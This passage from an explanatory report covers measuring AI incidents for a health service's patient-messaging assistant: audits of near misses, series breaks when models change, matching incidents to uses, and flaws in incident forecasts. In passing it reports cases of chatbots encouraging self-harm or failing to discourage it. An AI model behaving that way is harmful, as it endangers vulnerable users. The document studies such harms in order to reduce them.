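Averaging these results would be a mistake, because they may all be correct. The assistant may draft better replies to the old test messages while patients send it harder ones. Staff may have become more alert after a training course. Or the assistant may be making a new kind of error that the test doesn't cover and that staff have so far caught.

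The increase in near misses exceeds the 15-point threshold, so the service starts the audit. Clinicians review 2,000 random drafts from each year without knowing which year each draft comes from. They find dangerous errors in 50 drafts from the second year and 55 from the third, a ratio of 1.1 with a 95% interval of roughly 0.75 to 1.6. The share of staff reporting near misses more than doubled, so better detection or a greater willingness to report probably explains most of the increase.

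If the clinicians had instead found 110 dangerous drafts from the third year, the flat incident count would mean staff were catching many more errors. Patients would be no worse off yet, but their safety would depend more on tired people reading carefully. The service should then restrict the assistant to simpler messages without waiting for the incident count to rise.

Other disagreements also call for a specific check.

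| Pattern | Possible explanations | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| More cases in public databases, none in the service | The failure doesn't apply here, or nobody has noticed it | Test the assistant for that failure |
| Staff report saving time, but patients wait as long as before | Checking takes up the time saved, or demand has grown | Time a random sample of messages with and without the assistant |
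| Forecasters expect more harm, but incidents are flat | The forecast is early, or wrong | Keep it unchanged and score it on the agreed date |

While a check is under way, the service can act on the more worrying signal if the action is cheap and easy to reverse. For example, it could add a second reader for messages about medication, but not cancel the contract.

### Keeping a series going after a break

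The test, database rules and AI model behind a series will almost certainly change over ten years. Whenever one does, the service should run the old and new versions side by side for a while and mark the break on its chart.

Suppose the assistant scores 98% on the 300 stored messages, then 72% on a harder set written by clinicians. If the service hadn't run the same model on both sets, the chart would seem to show a sharp decline in performance. Results from one model aren't enough to convert old scores into new ones, so the service should plot the two tests as separate lines. The old test is still useful for detecting problems, such as a new model dropping to 90% on the easy messages.

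A database can change less visibly. On 1 October 2026 the AI Incident Database adopted the second version of its editorial guide. Atherton and McGregor now allow separate entries for a whole campaign and for individual events within it, where both are useful, so one disinformation campaign might add several incidents to the total. The guide also expands the vocabulary for AI systems but doesn't require editors to research the missing labels in older records. A search by type of system may therefore find more cases from recent years because their labels are more complete.

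Atherton and McGregor advise anyone using a downloaded copy of the database for an audit to record its date and check important findings against the live site. Users can also keep the old copy and, if the classification rules change, classify the same 100 cases under both the old and new rules. If the old rules give 40 incidents and the new ones give 50, the chart should include both figures for that period. Multiplying the counts for all earlier years by 1.25 would assume that the change affected every year equally.

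The hardest break in the data comes when the provider replaces the model. Ideally, both models draft replies to the same 2,000 messages, and staff send only the old model's replies. At three incidents per 100,000 messages, a trial this short would produce an average of 0.06 incidents, which is too few to compare harm. Clinicians can instead compare dangerous errors in the drafts, without knowing which model wrote each draft.

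After the switch, the service should count incidents and messages separately for the new model. If the first month has no incidents in about 42,000 messages, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 7 per 100,000. That is more than twice the rate in the service's first year, so the service can conclude very little from one month without incidents. If the provider switches models without warning, the service can still make a partial comparison using the stored messages and the old model's drafts.

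### Matching past incidents to a new use

Public databases may describe failures that the health service hasn't met yet, but the service needs a way to find the relevant ones. Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026) explain in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* that searching by model name works badly, because a popular model has incidents from many unrelated uses and a relevant failure may involve a different model.

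Their post describes a method developed by Trustible, a company that sells AI governance software and sponsors the database. For each incident, a language model writes a short statement of what the system was for, as someone might have written it before anything went wrong. It writes a similar statement for each AI use in a company's inventory. Software then converts the statements into numbers that represent their meaning and finds the closest pairs. The post gives no figures for accuracy and warns that the language model may misstate what a system was for.

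Searching for incidents by purpose alone can also miss useful cases. Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 includes a surgical navigation system that allegedly contributed to a patient's stroke, and Google's earthquake alerts, which reportedly underestimated a major earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. A search for medical AI would find the first case but miss the second, which is more useful to a service whose assistant decides which messages are urgent.

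In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) compare several features at once, including the technology, field, users and type of output, along with the similarity of the descriptions. They trained a ranking model on AI products and incidents from the AIAAIC Repository. For 50 new products, they compared its suggestions with those of a method that used only text similarity. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged the feature-based suggestion more relevant in 86.2% of 246 comparisons, and in 85.3% of comparisons for products from the following 20 months.

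GPT-4o judged these comparisons and also supplied the relevance ratings used in training, so the results are less independent than they look. It is reassuring that one of the researchers agreed with GPT-4o's choice in 43 of 50 sampled comparisons. The system did better than a simple text search, but that doesn't establish that its suggestions help anyone prevent harm. In a separate study, 21 people rated their own risk plans more highly after using the system, but the study had no control group.

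The participants' objections are the most useful part of the work. One pointed out that a privacy incident might not apply to a company that already had its users' informed consent. Tang and colleagues used such comments to add 13 features, including existing safeguards, vulnerable groups and the country. The system then won 91.4% of comparisons with the text search, up from 86.2%, but GPT-4o was applying new criteria by then, so the rise doesn't measure the improvement. The added features simplify what people said. For example, software can record that staff check every draft, but someone has to find out whether they still read carefully at the end of a long shift.

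Counting the matches from a search of an incident database is riskier than reading them. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. In the OECD's monitor, a language model found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

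An organisation that searches several databases also has to remove duplicate records. Allmendinger and colleagues first joined records that shared an incident number or a web address. They then looked for similar descriptions dated within 45 days of each other and had a language model decide which ones concerned the same event. They instructed the model to keep records separate when in doubt, because a missed duplicate can be removed later but a wrong merger loses an incident. This is the right rule for finding unfamiliar failures, though it makes totals somewhat too high.

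### Why forecasts of incident counts inherit the bias

Incident counts also tempt people to extend the curve. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that recorded incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to the AI Incident Database. If the 362 incidents recorded for 2025 grew at that rate, the total for 2030 would be:

362 × 1.5^5 ≈ 2,750

The same 50% annual growth could come from a 20% annual rise in harm and a 25% annual rise in the share of harms that reach the database, since 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5. Recorded incidents would then increase 7.6-fold over five years, while actual harm increased 2.5-fold. If the database already captured 40% of harms in 2025, it would have to capture an impossible 122% in 2030 to match the forecast. Growth in recorded incidents would therefore have to slow, even if harm kept growing at the same pace.

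More elaborate statistics don't solve this problem. Abraham and colleagues fitted a standard time-series model, ARIMA(0,1,1), to the database's self-driving car incidents. Their classification put these incidents in a phase of rapid expansion in early 2025, and the model predicted a return to a lower, more stable level. But without an added trend term, this type of model always predicts a constant level, based on an average of past months weighted towards recent ones. After an unusually high month it will predict a fall, whatever is happening on the roads. And since the database barely tracks California's mandatory collision reports, even an accurate forecast of its incidents would predict collisions poorly.

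Testing the model on past years also can't show how many harms the editors missed. A researcher can fit it to data up to 2022, predict the following years and compare the predictions with the recorded counts, but a good match shows only that the model can predict what editors will record.

Nowcasting, or estimating the current total, is more modest and more useful. Suppose a database has usually received 60% of a year's eventual incidents by the end of that year. If it holds 240 of this year's incidents at the end of December, the final total will probably be about 400. The correction depends on the type of incident. Abraham and colleagues found an average reporting delay of 170 days for self-driving cars, but a median of one day for deepfakes since 2021. Nowcasting doesn't account for harms that nobody reports.

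Forecasts of incident counts can help a regulator or database operator plan staffing. If it expects 400 reports instead of 240, it can hire enough people to read them. The health service would learn more by forecasting its own incidents per 100,000 messages, because it decides what counts as an incident and knows the total number of messages.

### What a small organisation can do alone

A small clinic can do the essential parts of this in about four days in the first year and three days a year after that.

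| When | Time | Task |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 day | Write two questions, define incidents and near misses, and fix thresholds |
| Each quarter | Half a day | Count messages and incidents, and read newly recorded cases with a similar purpose or failure |
| Each year | 1 day | Repeat the fixed test and the staff survey, score last year's forecast and save dated copies of the data |

The clinic can use public sources for much of the background. The AI Incident Database offers free charts that show the growth in incidents and the delay before each is first reported. Building a composite index or a forecasting model would take more time and add little. With a few thousand messages a year, the clinic can't estimate a trend in rare harms, but it can catch a dangerous error and stop it from happening again.

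Organisations need to pool their records to measure rare harms. If five health services each had the same figures as the hypothetical one, together they would have 30 incidents in the first year and 45 in the second. The rate would still fall by 40%, but the 95% interval for the ratio would narrow to about 0.4 to 0.95, which is reasonable evidence of an improvement. Pooling works only if all five use the same definitions and have broadly similar patients and practices.

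American anaesthetists set an encouraging precedent. After insurance premiums rose in the 1970s, their professional society and malpractice insurers began to pool confidential claims to develop safer practices. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for anaesthetists who adopted them. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Other medical advances probably helped, but the study cites the project as a major reason.

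The study recommends that insurers build a similar shared database for AI incidents. It also recommends that governments require disclosure of severe incidents and set up a voluntary, anonymous reporting system at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) put common data fields and standards for incident management on the agenda at a NIST workshop in May 2026. Without common fields, pooled records would need the same laborious matching as news reports.

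An organisation will probably need a regulator's help to get some of the missing data. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU AI Act makes providers of high-risk systems monitor them after release but doesn't specify how to analyse the results. The authorities that receive incident reports also have no duty to combine them. A regulator could require providers to report a common denominator, such as the number of patient messages each model handles, and publish the totals with the incidents. It could also require providers to keep an old model available for a few weeks after releasing its replacement, because a small clinic has little power to negotiate this itself.
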